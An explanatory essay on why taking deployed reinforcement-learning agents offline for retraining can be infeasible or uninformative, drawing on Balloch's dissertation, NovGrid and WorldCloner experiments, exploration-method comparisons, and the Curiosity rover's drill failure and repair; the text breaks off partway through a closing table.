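# Taking Deployed Robots and Other Agents Offline for Retraining

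## Two objections to retraining a deployed agent offline

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a program that writes and runs code, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Most agents built with neural networks stop learning once they are deployed. When their surroundings change and their performance falls, developers usually retrain them on stored data and deploy the new version.

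*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raises two objections to retraining a deployed agent offline. Some agents cannot leave service for retraining. Retraining also needs data from the changed surroundings, which nobody has until something has acted there. Balloch's examples of agents that could not adjust come from games. A human player found a strategy that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, could not counter, and researchers beat the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games. Neither program could learn during play, so neither learned from its defeats.

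### Agents, policies and changed environments

The rule by which an agent turns observations into actions is its policy, today usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds a policy by trial: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy so that future rewards grow. The standard mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process, which Balloch writes as M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩:

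- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- R is the reward function, which assigns a number to an action taken in a state.
- P is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken a particular action in a particular state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Each r is a reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy is therefore good or bad only relative to a given reward function R and transition probabilities P.

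Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function R and the transition function P stay fixed. Balloch relaxes this assumption for what he calls a novelty, a sudden change that nobody could anticipate and that training did not include. A novelty turns the source process, in which the agent learned, into a target process, in which it must now work. He counts everything except the agent's decision-making as environment, including its body and sensors, so a damaged leg on a walking robot changes P just as a new obstacle in its path does.

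*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a door that has been re-keyed, so the old key no longer opens it. The agent stands in the same place and issues the same command, but the door now stays closed. Novelties can also make a task easier. If somebody removes the lock, an agent that still fetches the key wastes time but succeeds as often as before, so its success rate doesn't show that anything has changed.

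The dissertation also assumes that the agent's goal, the number of its actions and the format of its observations stay the same. Balloch leaves gradual change, such as slow sensor drift, to later research.

### The argument

An agent can cope with change by being robust or by adapting. Training on many variations in advance makes an agent robust, so that its policy tolerates conditions it has not met. Balloch grants that this is simple to arrange, but argues that in complex environments, making adaptation unnecessary may take more data and computing time than is feasible.

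Recent results with software agents suggest the same thing. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studied terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Further training on ordinary tasks raised their success rates in both familiar and altered environments but did not narrow the gap between the two. Adding altered environments to the training helped more, but even with the more successful of two such training sets, the agent solved 59.8% of unaltered tasks on the first attempt and 29.5% of altered ones.

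That leaves adaptation, and offline retraining is its simplest form. Operators of recommender systems already work this way: they wait until performance has dropped far enough and then retrain, either from scratch or from the existing model. Balloch's case against relying on it runs in this order:

1. Taking a deployed agent such as a robot out of service for a training update is not always possible.
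2. Offline training presupposes that somebody has already gathered enough data from the environment as it is after the change.
3. If such data do exist, a deployed system was performing poorly in the changed environment while it gathered them, which is undesirable and can be dangerous.

His conclusion is that agents should be able to adapt online, meaning during operation and from their own current experience.

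The claim about withdrawal is modest, and the dissertation's introduction states it without specifying which agents it covers or why. The claim about data is broader and applies to any agent whose environment has changed in a way that earlier records do not show. The last step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the deployed agent collects the data itself. A human operator or a second machine on a test site could collect some of the data.

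An agent that adapts online can also perform poorly while it collects data. It has to act in the changed environment before it can learn from it, and its early attempts may be worse than the old policy. Balloch and colleagues warn that an agent which continues ordinary reinforcement learning after a change can need hundreds of thousands of interactions to find the new best policy. Balloch also concedes the hazard of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains only on new data. This hazard is more serious for online methods, because a network that forgets on the job may cause an accident rather than just fail a laboratory test. Since both approaches involve a period of bad performance, the choice between them depends on how long that period lasts and how much harm it does.

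Liu, Mazumder and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *AI Autonomy* (2022), but their objection was that engineers decide when an agent learns. They wanted agents to learn on the job, on their own initiative, rather than wait for periodic offline retraining. Their example is a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When it meets a stranger, it asks their name, takes pictures, and uses them to recognise that guest the next time. The robot can collect this training data at little risk to anyone, but a driverless car that meets an unfamiliar road layout has no equally harmless way to learn the right response.

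### Two meanings of "offline"

In Balloch's argument, "offline" can describe either a robot withdrawn from service or a policy trained from stored data.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of offline training. An existing policy, possibly an unknown one, collects a dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The dataset stays fixed during training, the training process never interacts with the environment, and the new policy is deployed only once training is complete. Levine and colleagues wanted such methods because trial and error is expensive for robots and dangerous for driverless cars. Online adaptation looks attractive for the same machines, so the dangers of trial and error count against it too.

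The definition doesn't require the old agent to stop. A company can train a new policy in a data centre while its whole fleet continues to work under the old one. A robot withdrawn from service can also train online, by fresh trial and error on a test site. Balloch's objection about withdrawal applies only when retraining interrupts the agent's work, but his objection about data applies to all training from stored records.

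The term "batch reinforcement learning" adds to the confusion. Levine and colleagues treat it as another name for offline reinforcement learning, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that it may also refer to training in repeated rounds, with new data gathered between them. Each round is then offline, but the process as a whole still collects data from the environment.

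### The five steps of offline retraining

Retraining involves more than the hours a computer spends on training. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets out an update loop for robots in long-term use that corresponds closely to these five steps:

1. **Detect.** Engineers or a monitoring program notice that the policy no longer fits. They need a rule for how large a drop in performance justifies retraining.
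2. **Collect.** The agent, or somebody in its place, gathers post-novelty data: records of what happens when actions are taken after the change. Useful records include the sensor readings, the commanded action, the outcome, any human intervention and the version of the model in use.
3. **Train.** Engineers update the policy on these records, often together with older ones to limit forgetting.
4. **Validate.** They test the candidate on both new and existing tasks and check that it respects safety limits. For high-risk work, the monograph recommends starting in simulation or a restricted workspace and widening the scope gradually.
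5. **Install.** The new policy replaces the old one. Engineers keep the previous checkpoint, a saved version of the model's parameters, so that they can restore it if the update goes wrong.

The steps differ in how much they need the agent. Training needs no robot. Validation may need one for a time, and installation usually interrupts work, if only for a restart. Collection needs something to act in the changed environment, and often only the deployed agent is available. Balloch's two objections conflict at this step. An operator who withdraws the agent at the first sign of trouble avoids degraded operation, meaning continued work with a policy that no longer fits, but also loses the source of data for the new policy.

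Many changes do not require the whole sequence. *Physical AI* recommends matching the size of the update to the diagnosis. A new observation may be enough to correct the agent's estimate of its present situation. Repeated errors may justify re-estimating a few physical quantities, such as friction or the weight of a load. The monograph suggests new data and retraining of the network only when the model lacks some mechanism. The lighter corrections can run during operation and need not alter the main model, so a change that seems to require retraining may require only a new estimate of a physical quantity.

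### What can make withdrawal infeasible

Several circumstances can stand between an agent and the workshop:

- **No physical access or data link.** If engineers can neither reach the agent nor communicate with it, its records cannot come out and a new policy cannot go in. A slow link is a partial case: it may carry a few corrected settings but not a large neural network.
- **No safe way to stop mid-task.** An aircraft in flight cannot pause for an update, and a robot that is holding up a heavy load must first put it down.
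- **No spare unit.** Where one machine does the whole job, withdrawing it ends the service, and engineers have no second machine for collecting data or testing the new policy.
- **Prohibitive downtime.** The operator could stop the agent, but the interruption would cost more than the poor performance it was meant to cure.
- **Changes that come faster than the five steps.** By the time the new policy is ready, the environment has changed again.

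An operator can get around some of these obstacles by buying a spare robot or scheduling the update for a quiet night, but no amount of money makes it safe to switch off a flight controller in the air. Software is easier to withdraw because a second copy costs little and can take over while the first one is stopped. The objection about withdrawal may therefore hardly apply to a coding assistant, even when the objection about data still does.

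The pace of change is a problem even for agents that never leave service. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the usual procedure gathers data in the past, trains in the present and deploys in the future, while time in the environment passes independently. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise explicitly assumes that the environment's time passes regardless of what the agent does.

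Suppose a change occurs every D hours and the five steps take L hours. If L is smaller than D, the agent works with an outdated policy for a fraction L/D of the time. If L is larger than D, every new policy is out of date by the time it is installed. Faster training helps much only if training takes up a large part of L, and collection and validation often take longer.

### An invented example of the costs

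The following figures are invented to show how the choice between retraining and online adaptation can depend on a single quantity.

A factory robot encounters a sudden change. It keeps working under its old policy but produces 20 fewer units of value an hour than normal. The five steps of offline retraining take 71 hours from detection. If the robot runs in this degraded state throughout, the total loss is 71 × 20 = 1,420 units.

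Online adaptation loses more per hour than retraining, because the robot has to try actions that may fail. It loses 50 units an hour but recovers within 6 hours, for a total loss of 300. If both routes end in an equally good policy, online adaptation loses 1,120 fewer units than retraining. Retraining would have to finish within 15 hours to match it.

Now suppose that adaptation carries a 5% risk of an accident that would cost 30,000 units. The expected loss is 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500, which brings the total for online adaptation to 1,800 and makes retraining cheaper. The two options have the same expected cost at a risk of about 3.7%. To know which is better, an operator must be able to tell a 2% risk from a 5% risk, which is hard to do for a change that nobody has seen before.

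This calculation assumes that no accidents happen during degraded operation, which Balloch disputes. If 71 hours of work under the old policy carry even a 2% risk of the same accident, the total for retraining rises by 600 units to 2,020, and online adaptation is again the better option.

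## Why earlier data cannot teach a changed environment

Balloch's objection about data is easiest to examine in a small, fully described world. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a software environment for testing agents whose surroundings change without warning. It extends MiniGrid, a set of simple simulated grid worlds. In the standard example, an agent must reach a goal square behind a locked door. There are two keys, one yellow and one blue, and only the yellow key opens the door. The agent trains over many episodes, with the world reset before each one, until it reliably fetches the yellow key. Then, at an episode the experimenter has picked, the software changes the lock so that only the blue key works.

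The door and the keys look the same as before, so the agent can discover the change only by trying a key. Every record from before the change shows the yellow key opening the door.

### The limit on a policy trained from old records

Suppose exactly one of k keys opens the door after the change, and it could be any of them. Engineers train a policy on a log recorded before the change. The policy may try only one key.

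The derivation needs one assumption: the log is equally likely under each possibility. If D is the log and j the key that works afterwards, then P(D | j) is the same for every j from 1 to k. The rest is short:

1. Let pᵢ be the probability that the trained policy tries key i. Since the log has no connection with the new lock, pᵢ stays the same whichever key works.
2. If key j is the one that works, the policy succeeds with probability pⱼ.
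3. The policy tries only one key, so p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ is at most 1, and the average of these k numbers is at most 1/k.
4. The smallest number in a set cannot exceed the average. For at least one key, then, the policy succeeds with probability 1/k or less.

So no policy trained on the old log can guarantee a better chance of success than 1/k, which is what picking a key at random achieves. This limit does not depend on the size of the log, so more records from before the change would not help, and neither would a larger network. A policy that has learned from the log to fetch the yellow key does worse than a random one, because it fails every time unless the yellow key happens to be the right one again.

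An agent that can retry and remembers which keys have failed needs at most k attempts. If it tries the k keys in random order, the right key is equally likely to be in any position, so the average number of attempts is (1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2.

With five keys, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. An agent that can retry and remembers which keys failed opens the door within two attempts 40% of the time, needs three attempts on average and never needs more than five. An agent that picks at random from all five keys each time needs five attempts on average, with no upper limit.

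The agent with a memory still fails twice on average before it succeeds. In NovGrid, trying a wrong key wastes only a few moves. If a wrong key jammed the lock for good, the agent would get one attempt, and its chance of success would again be 20%. The advantage of learning on the spot therefore depends on the agent being able to survive and undo its failures.

### Three exceptions

The old log can help with the new lock if the old and new environments share a structure that the log contains. In MiniGrid, a key normally opens doors of its own colour. If the log covers many doors that follow this rule, and whoever changes the lock also repaints the door blue to match the new key, a policy can learn the rule from the old data and pick the right key at once.

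The old and new environments nearly always share some structure of this kind. The walls have not moved, and picking up a key works as it did before. Balloch likewise assumes that the environments before and after a novelty are more alike than two arbitrary tasks. The limit of 1/k applies only to the fact that changed, and an agent can still learn the rest from old data.

Engineers can also train a new policy in a simulator that includes the change. If they know that the blue key now opens the door, they can program this into the simulator and train without the real door. But that knowledge did not come from the old log. Someone tried the lock, asked the locksmith or planned the change, so a person, rather than the agent, collected the data.

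A policy can also learn to search. If the working key varies from one training episode to the next, no single key is reliable, so the policy with the highest return tries different keys until one works. All this training can take place before deployment. The network's parameters need not change afterwards, provided that the policy has some memory of its recent attempts. Some drones and legged robots adjust to new conditions on this principle.

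A searching policy has the same 1/k chance on its first attempt as any other policy, but it can make a second attempt without retraining. This is the most serious exception to Balloch's objection, because the policy copes with a change without any training data from after it. But its training has to include the right kind of variation. A policy that has learned to try keys one at a time would not get through a door that now needs two keys at once, which is another of the changes built into NovGrid.

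### Barriers, shortcuts and deltas

NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made changes. Some alter objects, such as the lock. Others alter the agent's actions, so that it has to issue the "pick up" command twice, for example, or moves two squares at a time instead of one. Balloch and colleagues also sort the changes by their effect on the best solution:

- A barrier novelty makes the best solution longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two.
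- A shortcut novelty makes it shorter, as when a locked door no longer needs a key.
- A delta novelty leaves the length the same but requires different actions, as when the blue key replaces the yellow one.

Barriers and deltas usually make the old policy fail, and the fall in reward shows that something has changed. A shortcut, such as the removed lock, doesn't lower the reward, so the change can go unnoticed.

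The 2022 NovGrid paper proposes four measures of how well an agent copes with a changed environment. Adaptive efficiency is the number of interactions the agent needs there before its performance levels off, and asymptotic adaptive performance is the level it reaches. One-shot adaptive performance is the agent's score after a single episode in it. Resilience measures how well the old policy performs before any adaptation, but its definition has changed. The NovGrid paper defines it as the old policy's advantage over an agent that acts at random (higher is better), whereas Balloch's dissertation defines it as the drop from the agent's best earlier performance (lower is better).

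Balloch and colleagues tried these measures on an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agent worked in a 6×6 grid with two keys. After 500,000 training steps the lock changed, and the old policy then scored only 0.05, compared with zero for a random agent. The PPO agent took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at a reward of about 0.8, which was lower than before the change.

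With two keys, an agent that remembers its failures needs at most two attempts, so a lack of information about the lock cannot explain the agent's 300,000 steps. PPO learns through many small adjustments to a neural network rather than by keeping a list of candidate keys. Those adjustments have to make a long chain of moves towards the yellow key less probable and another chain towards the blue key more probable. The agent also receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, so picking up the blue key earns nothing. Access to the new environment removes the 1/k limit, but in practice slow learning can take up nearly all of the recovery time.

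### Which ways of exploring help

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward learns little about the alternatives. Exploration methods make its behaviour depend on something besides expected reward. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) tested whether exploration methods designed for unchanging environments also help after a sudden change. The paper refers to eleven exploration algorithms, but its results cover ten, all built on PPO, plus PPO alone.

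Four of the ten methods show the range of approaches. NoisyNets adds random noise to the parameters of the policy network. RE3 gives the agent a bonus for visiting states unlike those it has already seen. DIAYN rewards the agent for developing several clearly different behaviors. ICM gives a bonus when the agent fails to predict the result of its own action, and ignores features of the world that the agent's actions do not influence.

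The agents faced four changes in grid worlds, with ten runs per method, and one change to a simulated two-legged walker, with five runs per method. In DoorKeyChange, a different key opens the door. In LavaNotSafe, harmless lava becomes deadly, and in CrossingBarrier, deadly lava replaces ordinary walls. In ThighIncrease, the walker's thighs grow from 0.15 to 0.3 metres. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, an agent took to reach 95% of the best performance in the changed environment.

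| Method | DoorKeyChange | LavaNotSafe (share of runs that recovered) | CrossingBarrier | ThighIncrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.50 | 2.56 (60%) | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 (80%) | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 (20%) | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| DIAYN | 1.52 | 3.65 (30%) | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 (30%) | 0.77 | 4.18 |

According to the study, randomness and deliberate variety help most consistently. NoisyNets, for example, needed about a third fewer steps than PPO alone on the new key and half as many on the walker.

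The averages leave out runs that never recovered, which makes some methods look faster than they are. RE3 looks fastest on LavaNotSafe, but only 20% of its runs recovered. The study also calculates a combined score, the mean of the final reward before the change and the average reward during a fixed period after it. RE3 scores 0.68 on LavaNotSafe, compared with 0.74 for PPO alone and 0.84 for NoisyNets. ICM's average number of steps to recover is also doubtful, because it exceeds the 5 million steps that the study's appendix allots to this task after the change.

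The study also included LavaProof, in which deadly lava becomes harmless and opens a shorter route. Its step counts for this change are hard to use because six of the eleven entries are identical, at about 20,500 steps with no variation between runs. The old route probably still earned more than 95% of the best possible reward, in which case an agent that kept taking it would count as recovered at the first measurement. The settings are consistent with this explanation, since PPO gathered 10,240 steps before each update and two such rounds make 20,480. ICM has one of the six identical entries, yet the study reports that it often missed the shortcut.

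NoisyNets did badly on LavaProof. Among runs that had mastered the original maze, 71% of those with NoisyNets reached the required level after the change, compared with 100% of those with PPO alone. The best method therefore depends on the change, and by definition nobody knows a novelty in advance. Balloch, whose dissertation includes the same experiments, adds that general-purpose exploration is unlikely to help much with difficult barriers, because so little of the old solution carries over.

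The study suggests that a method like ICM, which is built to ignore whatever the agent did not cause, will also tend to ignore a change in the environment. That is plausible, but no experiment tested this feature of ICM separately from its others.

### WorldCloner's rules

PPO is slow partly because it learns only from what happens to the agent. With a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions, an agent can also practise in simulation. Balloch and colleagues built such a system, WorldCloner, in their 2023 paper on neuro-symbolic world models. It is neuro-symbolic because it combines a neural network, the PPO policy, with explicit rules that serve as the world model.

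Each rule has three parts: the conditions under which it applies, the action, and the effect. One rule might state that if the agent stands in front of the locked door with the yellow key and issues the "unlock" command, the door unlocks. The conditions are ranges of values, such as a block of squares in which moving forward has the same effect. After each action, the program compares the outcome with its rules:

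1. If a rule predicted the outcome, nothing changes.
2. If no rule covers the case, the program adds one for exactly that situation.
3. If a rule has the right action and effect but its conditions are too narrow, the program widens them.
4. If a rule predicted a different effect, the program splits its conditions so that they no longer include the situation.

When the yellow key fails, the fourth case applies. The unlocking rule covered only this situation, so the split leaves nothing of it. The program deletes it and adds a rule that the yellow key has no effect. This correction takes one observation, whereas a neural world model may need many.

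The correction rules out the yellow key but does not make the agent fetch the blue one, because the policy is still a neural network and has to be retrained. Learning stops after the original training and resumes when the same rule fails twice in a row or predictions fail repeatedly in the same state. The policy then trains on 60% real and 40% simulated experience. In the simulated attempts, the yellow key never opens the door, so the expected reward for taking it there falls, the agent's behaviour becomes more varied, and it eventually tries the blue key. With a larger share of simulated experience, the agent did not fully recover its performance.

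Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO alone and with DreamerV2, a leading system of the time. DreamerV2's world model is a neural network, and its policy trains only on that model's predictions. They tested each system on 8×8 grids under three changes: DoorKeyChange, LavaProof and LavaHurts, in which harmless lava becomes deadly. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Change | Agent | Real steps to recover | Policy updates | Reward before | Reward after |
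|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKeyChange (delta) | PPO | 2,250,000 | 2.25 million | 0.973 | 0.971 |
| | DreamerV2 | 530,000 | 382 million | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| | WorldCloner | 980,000 | 1.63 million | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| LavaProof (shortcut) | PPO | 139,000 | 0.139 million | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| | DreamerV2 | never adapted | – | 0.965 | – |
| | WorldCloner | 83,000 | 0.138 million | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| LavaHurts (barrier) | PPO | 2,080,000 | 2.08 million | 0.992 | 0.971 |
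| | DreamerV2 | 1,050,000 | 756 million | 0.992 | 0.968 |
| | WorldCloner | 1,070,000 | 1.78 million | 0.992 | 0.972 |

WorldCloner needed about half as many real steps as PPO on DoorKeyChange and LavaHurts, but it did not beat DreamerV2 on either. On DoorKeyChange, DreamerV2 needed 46% fewer steps than WorldCloner (530,000 versus 980,000), though the paper describes this lead as slight. With three runs each, that gap could be partly luck. The paper also reports that results varied widely, and that in some runs DreamerV2 and WorldCloner found the new solution early but did not settle on it.

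WorldCloner's clear advantage over DreamerV2 is in computation, since DreamerV2 made 234 times as many policy updates on DoorKeyChange. WorldCloner's update counts in the table equal its real steps divided by 0.6, so they appear to include both real and simulated steps. On LavaProof that total is almost the same as PPO's, so the rules saved real steps there by moving 40% of the practice into simulation. This would still benefit a physical robot, because simulated failures do no damage.

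The step counts for LavaProof need the same caution as those in the exploration study. Balloch and colleagues count an agent as recovered when it reaches 95% of its final reward, which is about 0.94 here, but PPO and WorldCloner were already scoring 0.972, above that threshold, before the change. The final rewards are better evidence that both found the shortcut.

### Why DreamerV2 never found the shortcut

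In the LavaProof maze, a pool of lava lies along the side nearest the goal. Before the change, stepping into the lava destroys the agent, so all three agents learn to go around it. The reward for reaching the goal on an 8×8 grid is 1 − t/640, where t is the number of steps, so a reward of 0.972 corresponds to about 18 steps and 0.991 to about 6. After the change, the lava is safe, and crossing it cuts the route to about a third of its length.

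DreamerV2 went on taking the long route for 2.5 million steps. Balloch and colleagues explain the failure as a closed loop:

1. The world model, trained before the change, predicts that lava is deadly.
2. The policy trains only on those predictions, so it avoids the lava.
3. The agent never touches the lava, so it collects no evidence that the lava is now safe.
4. The long route still leads to the goal, just as the model predicts, so nothing prompts a correction.

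PPO and WorldCloner discovered the change because their behaviour kept some random variation, which occasionally took them into the lava. Even so, both took more than 25,000 steps to begin responding. If an agent tries the revealing action with probability ε in each episode, it gets its first piece of evidence after 1/ε episodes on average. That is a thousand episodes at ε = 0.001, and at ε = 0 the agent never gets the evidence.

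Online adaptation can therefore suffer from the same lack of data as offline training. DreamerV2 kept learning in the changed environment, but its new records looked just like the old ones. Offline retraining on those post-novelty records would also have failed, because none of them showed what happens when the agent steps into the lava. Useful data must come from the changed environment and include the action whose result has changed.

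Choosing more carefully among stored records does not solve this problem, because no selection can include a step into the lava if none of the records contains one. Balloch later developed a sampling method for DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, that trains the world model mainly on records that are new or poorly predicted, plus some random ones. When a simulated walker's thighs became shorter, it recovered about 1.5 times as fast as with purely random sampling, but no faster than with Curious Replay, an existing prioritisation method. None of the changes he tested was a shortcut.

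Missing a shortcut adds 12 steps to each of this agent's trips but does no harm. Finding it is risky, because the agent has to do something that was fatal every time before. In a simulation, a wrong guess loses one episode, but nobody would let a robot test at random whether its known hazards are still dangerous.

### What grid worlds cannot show about robots

The 1/k limit follows from logic, so it applies equally to robots and simulated agents. The measured recovery times do not apply as well to robots, because they depend on conditions that robots lack.

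Simulated steps take almost no time or labor. At one action per second, WorldCloner's 980,000 steps on DoorKeyChange would take a real robot more than 11 days of nonstop operation, and PPO's 2.25 million would take 26. An episode on this grid lasts at most 640 steps, so the 980,000 steps include at least 1,500 episodes. Before each one, the software puts the keys back and locks the door. With a real robot, somebody would have to do that by hand or build a machine for it.

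The grid worlds in these tests are also deterministic, so one failed attempt with a key shows that it is the wrong key. Real locks sometimes stick, so even the right key can fail. Suppose there are five keys and the right one fails 20% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the key is the right one falls from 20% to about 5%, so the agent may have to try it again later. Balloch and colleagues describe how several rules with the same conditions could represent a sticky lock, but none of their three test changes involves one.

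WorldCloner also receives a perfect description of its world. The simulator supplies the type, colour and position of each object, the contents of the agent's inventory and whether the door is locked. A robot must infer these things from cameras and other sensors. When a prediction fails, it must first work out whether the world has changed or it has misread the scene.

The changes are also simple, in that each happens at a single moment and the experimenter knows whether it makes the task harder or easier. Balloch acknowledges that his framework covers only single agents and has no numerical measure of how much two environments differ. It also leaves out changes in the behaviour of people or other machines, which he considers one of the most common sources of novelty.

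The simulated walker, which is closer to a robot because it has joints and moves continuously, shows that results from the grid don't always carry over. RE3 needed fewer steps than PPO alone on all three grid changes in the exploration table, but 27% more on the walker. Choosing RE3 for a legged machine because of its grid results could therefore slow the machine's recovery.

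## The Curiosity rover's drill

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012, and no engineer can reach it there. On 30 November 2016 a mechanism in its drill jammed, and for almost 18 months the rover could not take rock samples. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) found another way to drill and sent the rover new instructions by radio.

People redesigned this procedure without retraining a policy, but the case is still relevant to both of Balloch's objections. The rover could not return to a workshop, and no earlier record showed how to drill without the jammed part.

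### How the drill worked and how it failed

Lin, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Diagnosis and Operational Response to an In-Flight Failure*, give the engineers' own account, published in the proceedings of NASA's *46th Aerospace Mechanisms Symposium* (2022). The drill sits at the end of the rover's robotic arm. Before the failure, it took a sample in four stages:

1. The arm pressed two fixed posts, called stabilizers, against the rock with a force of 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kilograms on Earth. It then held still.
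2. A motorised mechanism inside the drill, the drill feed, pushed the bit forward between the stabilizers. The feed could travel 110 millimetres.
3. The bit rotated and hammered its way to a depth of 65 millimetres, while a control program adjusted the feed to keep a roughly constant pressure on the rock.
4. The feed pulled the bit back. This lined up the drill's chamber of rock powder with CHIMRA, a device that sieves the powder and divides it into portions for the rover's laboratory instruments.

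On 30 November the arm pressed the stabilizers against a rock called Precipice, but the feed motor did not turn. The motor controller raised the current to its limit, detected no movement and stopped the operation. The rover's software also saved a record of the motor's behaviour with 512 readings a second instead of the usual 8.

Engineers soon suspected the motor's brake. When the feed is idle, springs press a brake disc against a rotor on the motor shaft. An electromagnet releases the brake by pulling the disc away. Lakdawalla (2017), in *Curiosity's balky drill*, points out that no sensor registers whether the brake has released, so the engineers had to infer it from how the motor moved.

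### Experiments on the damaged machine

The engineers tried each diagnostic test on a rover on Earth before they ran it on Mars. According to JPL's *Curiosity Rover Team Examining New Drill Hiatus* (2016), they also kept the arm and wheels still at first, because shaking the drill could have changed the fault before they understood it.

They began on the next sol, or Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. They ran the motor without relying on its position sensor, and it stalled again, which made a faulty sensor a less likely cause. A stronger holding current in the brake's electromagnet did not help, and neither did the backup electromagnet. On sol 1543, a week after the failure, they switched on both electromagnets together and the motor ran.

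Seven more movements with the ordinary settings also succeeded. Then the rover vibrated its arm to process a sample, and the feed stalled again. This time the motor current spiked at the same angle in every turn. Something was dragging on the motor over about a third of each turn. A brake disc that had tilted and was rubbing on the rotor could have produced that pattern, but an obstruction in the gearbox would not have.

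To test this explanation, engineers on Earth pushed thin steel shims behind the brake disc of a similar motor. The altered motor dragged over about a third of a turn, roughly as strongly as the one on Mars. Opening and closing the brake repeatedly reduced the drag, as it had on Mars. The team never established whether loose debris, shifted parts or both had tilted the disc.

The engineers needed the shims because the unaltered copies worked perfectly. Lin and colleagues report that engineers had run other test motors far beyond their planned lifetime, and none had developed the fault. Tests on those motors would only have produced more data from a healthy drill. The engineers could build a useful copy of the damaged motor only after they had learned from experiments on Mars what to reproduce.

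Those experiments made the fault worse, because it grew with long or repeated use of the feed, and also with vibration. At the end of March 2017 the rover scooped up sand and shook it through a sieve for about 20 minutes, after which the feed would not move at all. For a week the team retried techniques that had worked before. The feed moved again only when they combined several of them, including higher currents, both electromagnets and extra heating.

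Balloch worries about poor performance during data collection, but on Curiosity, collecting data could destroy the mechanism the engineers were studying, and they did not know how many more tests it could survive.

### Extending the drill for good

With the bit pulled back behind the stabilizers, the drill could not touch most rocks. If the feed failed completely in that position, no new technique would help, so the team decided to extend the bit fully while the feed could still move and leave it there.

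The engineers needed four sols of careful movement to extend the bit by 58 millimetres, about half the distance. Mars then passed behind the Sun, which cut off communication for several weeks. The engineers left the drill pointing upwards, hoping that gravity would help free the brake. On 9 August 2017 they moved the feed the rest of the way in a single sol.

The feed has not worked reliably since. When the team extended the drill, nobody had drilled on Mars without stabilizers, so the team was giving up the old technique before it had proof that a new one would work. It could not go back if the new technique failed, but waiting for proof would have risked losing both.

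### Drilling with the arm

The new technique, feed-extended drilling, uses the arm to do what the feed used to do. The arm places the bit directly on the rock, presses lightly and drills a shallow pilot hole. It then pushes the turning bit deeper. JPL's *Curiosity Tests a New Way to Drill on Mars* (2018) compares the old technique to using a drill press and the new one to drilling freehand.

The feed could move only along one line, but the arm can move in five independent ways, so it can also push the bit sideways. Too much sideways force may jam the bit in the rock. JPL's *Mars Rover Mission Progresses Toward Resumed Drilling* explains that the arm's force sensor had mainly been used to halt the arm for the day if it met an unexpectedly large force. In the new technique, a program uses the sensor's readings during drilling to adjust the arm's position and relieve the sideways force.

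Engineers worked out the details on a near-twin of Curiosity at JPL. By September 2017 they had used it to drill limestone, siltstone and sandstone. Lakdawalla reports that the bit could skitter on the surface but still made a hole. The holes looked straight but curved enough for the bit to bind slightly when the arm pulled it out. The forces on the arm were higher than in ordinary drilling but within its design limits.

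Engineers had to repair the rover's twin on Earth before it could stand in for Curiosity. The twin's force sensor had stopped working before Curiosity's launch, and nobody had needed to replace it because the old technique hardly depended on it. The new technique relied on it, so engineers installed a sensor to match the one on Mars. Earth's gravity and air pressure still differed from those on Mars, which affects both the load on the arm and the way rock powder falls.

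Some measurements therefore had to be made on Mars. On 17 October 2017 the rover pressed its extended bit down on the ground and then applied smaller sideways forces while the sensor recorded them. The purpose, according to JPL's *Mars Rover Step Toward Possible Resumption of Drilling* (2017), was to learn how to use those readings during drilling. On 26 February 2018 the rover made a test hole about 1 centimetre deep, without hammering. The hole was too shallow for a sample, but the test confirmed that the technique worked mechanically.

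The engineers then added hammering. On 20 May 2018 the rover drilled about 50 millimetres into a rock called Duluth and collected its first full sample since the failure, as JPL's *Drilling Success* (2018) reports. The recovery took 521 sols, or about 536 Earth days.

The recovery was incomplete because the feed had also been needed to deliver the powder to CHIMRA. Engineers instead planned to hold the bit over a laboratory inlet and run the drill backwards to let the powder trickle out. This bypasses the sieve and makes the size of each portion uncertain, which is a problem for some of the laboratory experiments. Even so, Curiosity was still drilling in April 2026. JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Frees Its Drill From a Rock* describes how a 13-kilogram rock came out of the ground with the drill and how the rover eventually shook it off.

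### How the repair fits the five steps

The work on the drill follows the five steps of offline retraining, except that the engineers wrote a procedure instead of training a network.

| Step | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The motor controller registered the stall and stopped the drill | 30 November 2016 |
| Collect | Engineers tested the feed on Mars, altered a similar motor, drilled with the twin and measured forces on Martian ground | December 2016 to October 2017, with more data from the test hole in February 2018 |
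| Train | No training took place; engineers devised and revised the new drilling procedure | From about April 2017 |
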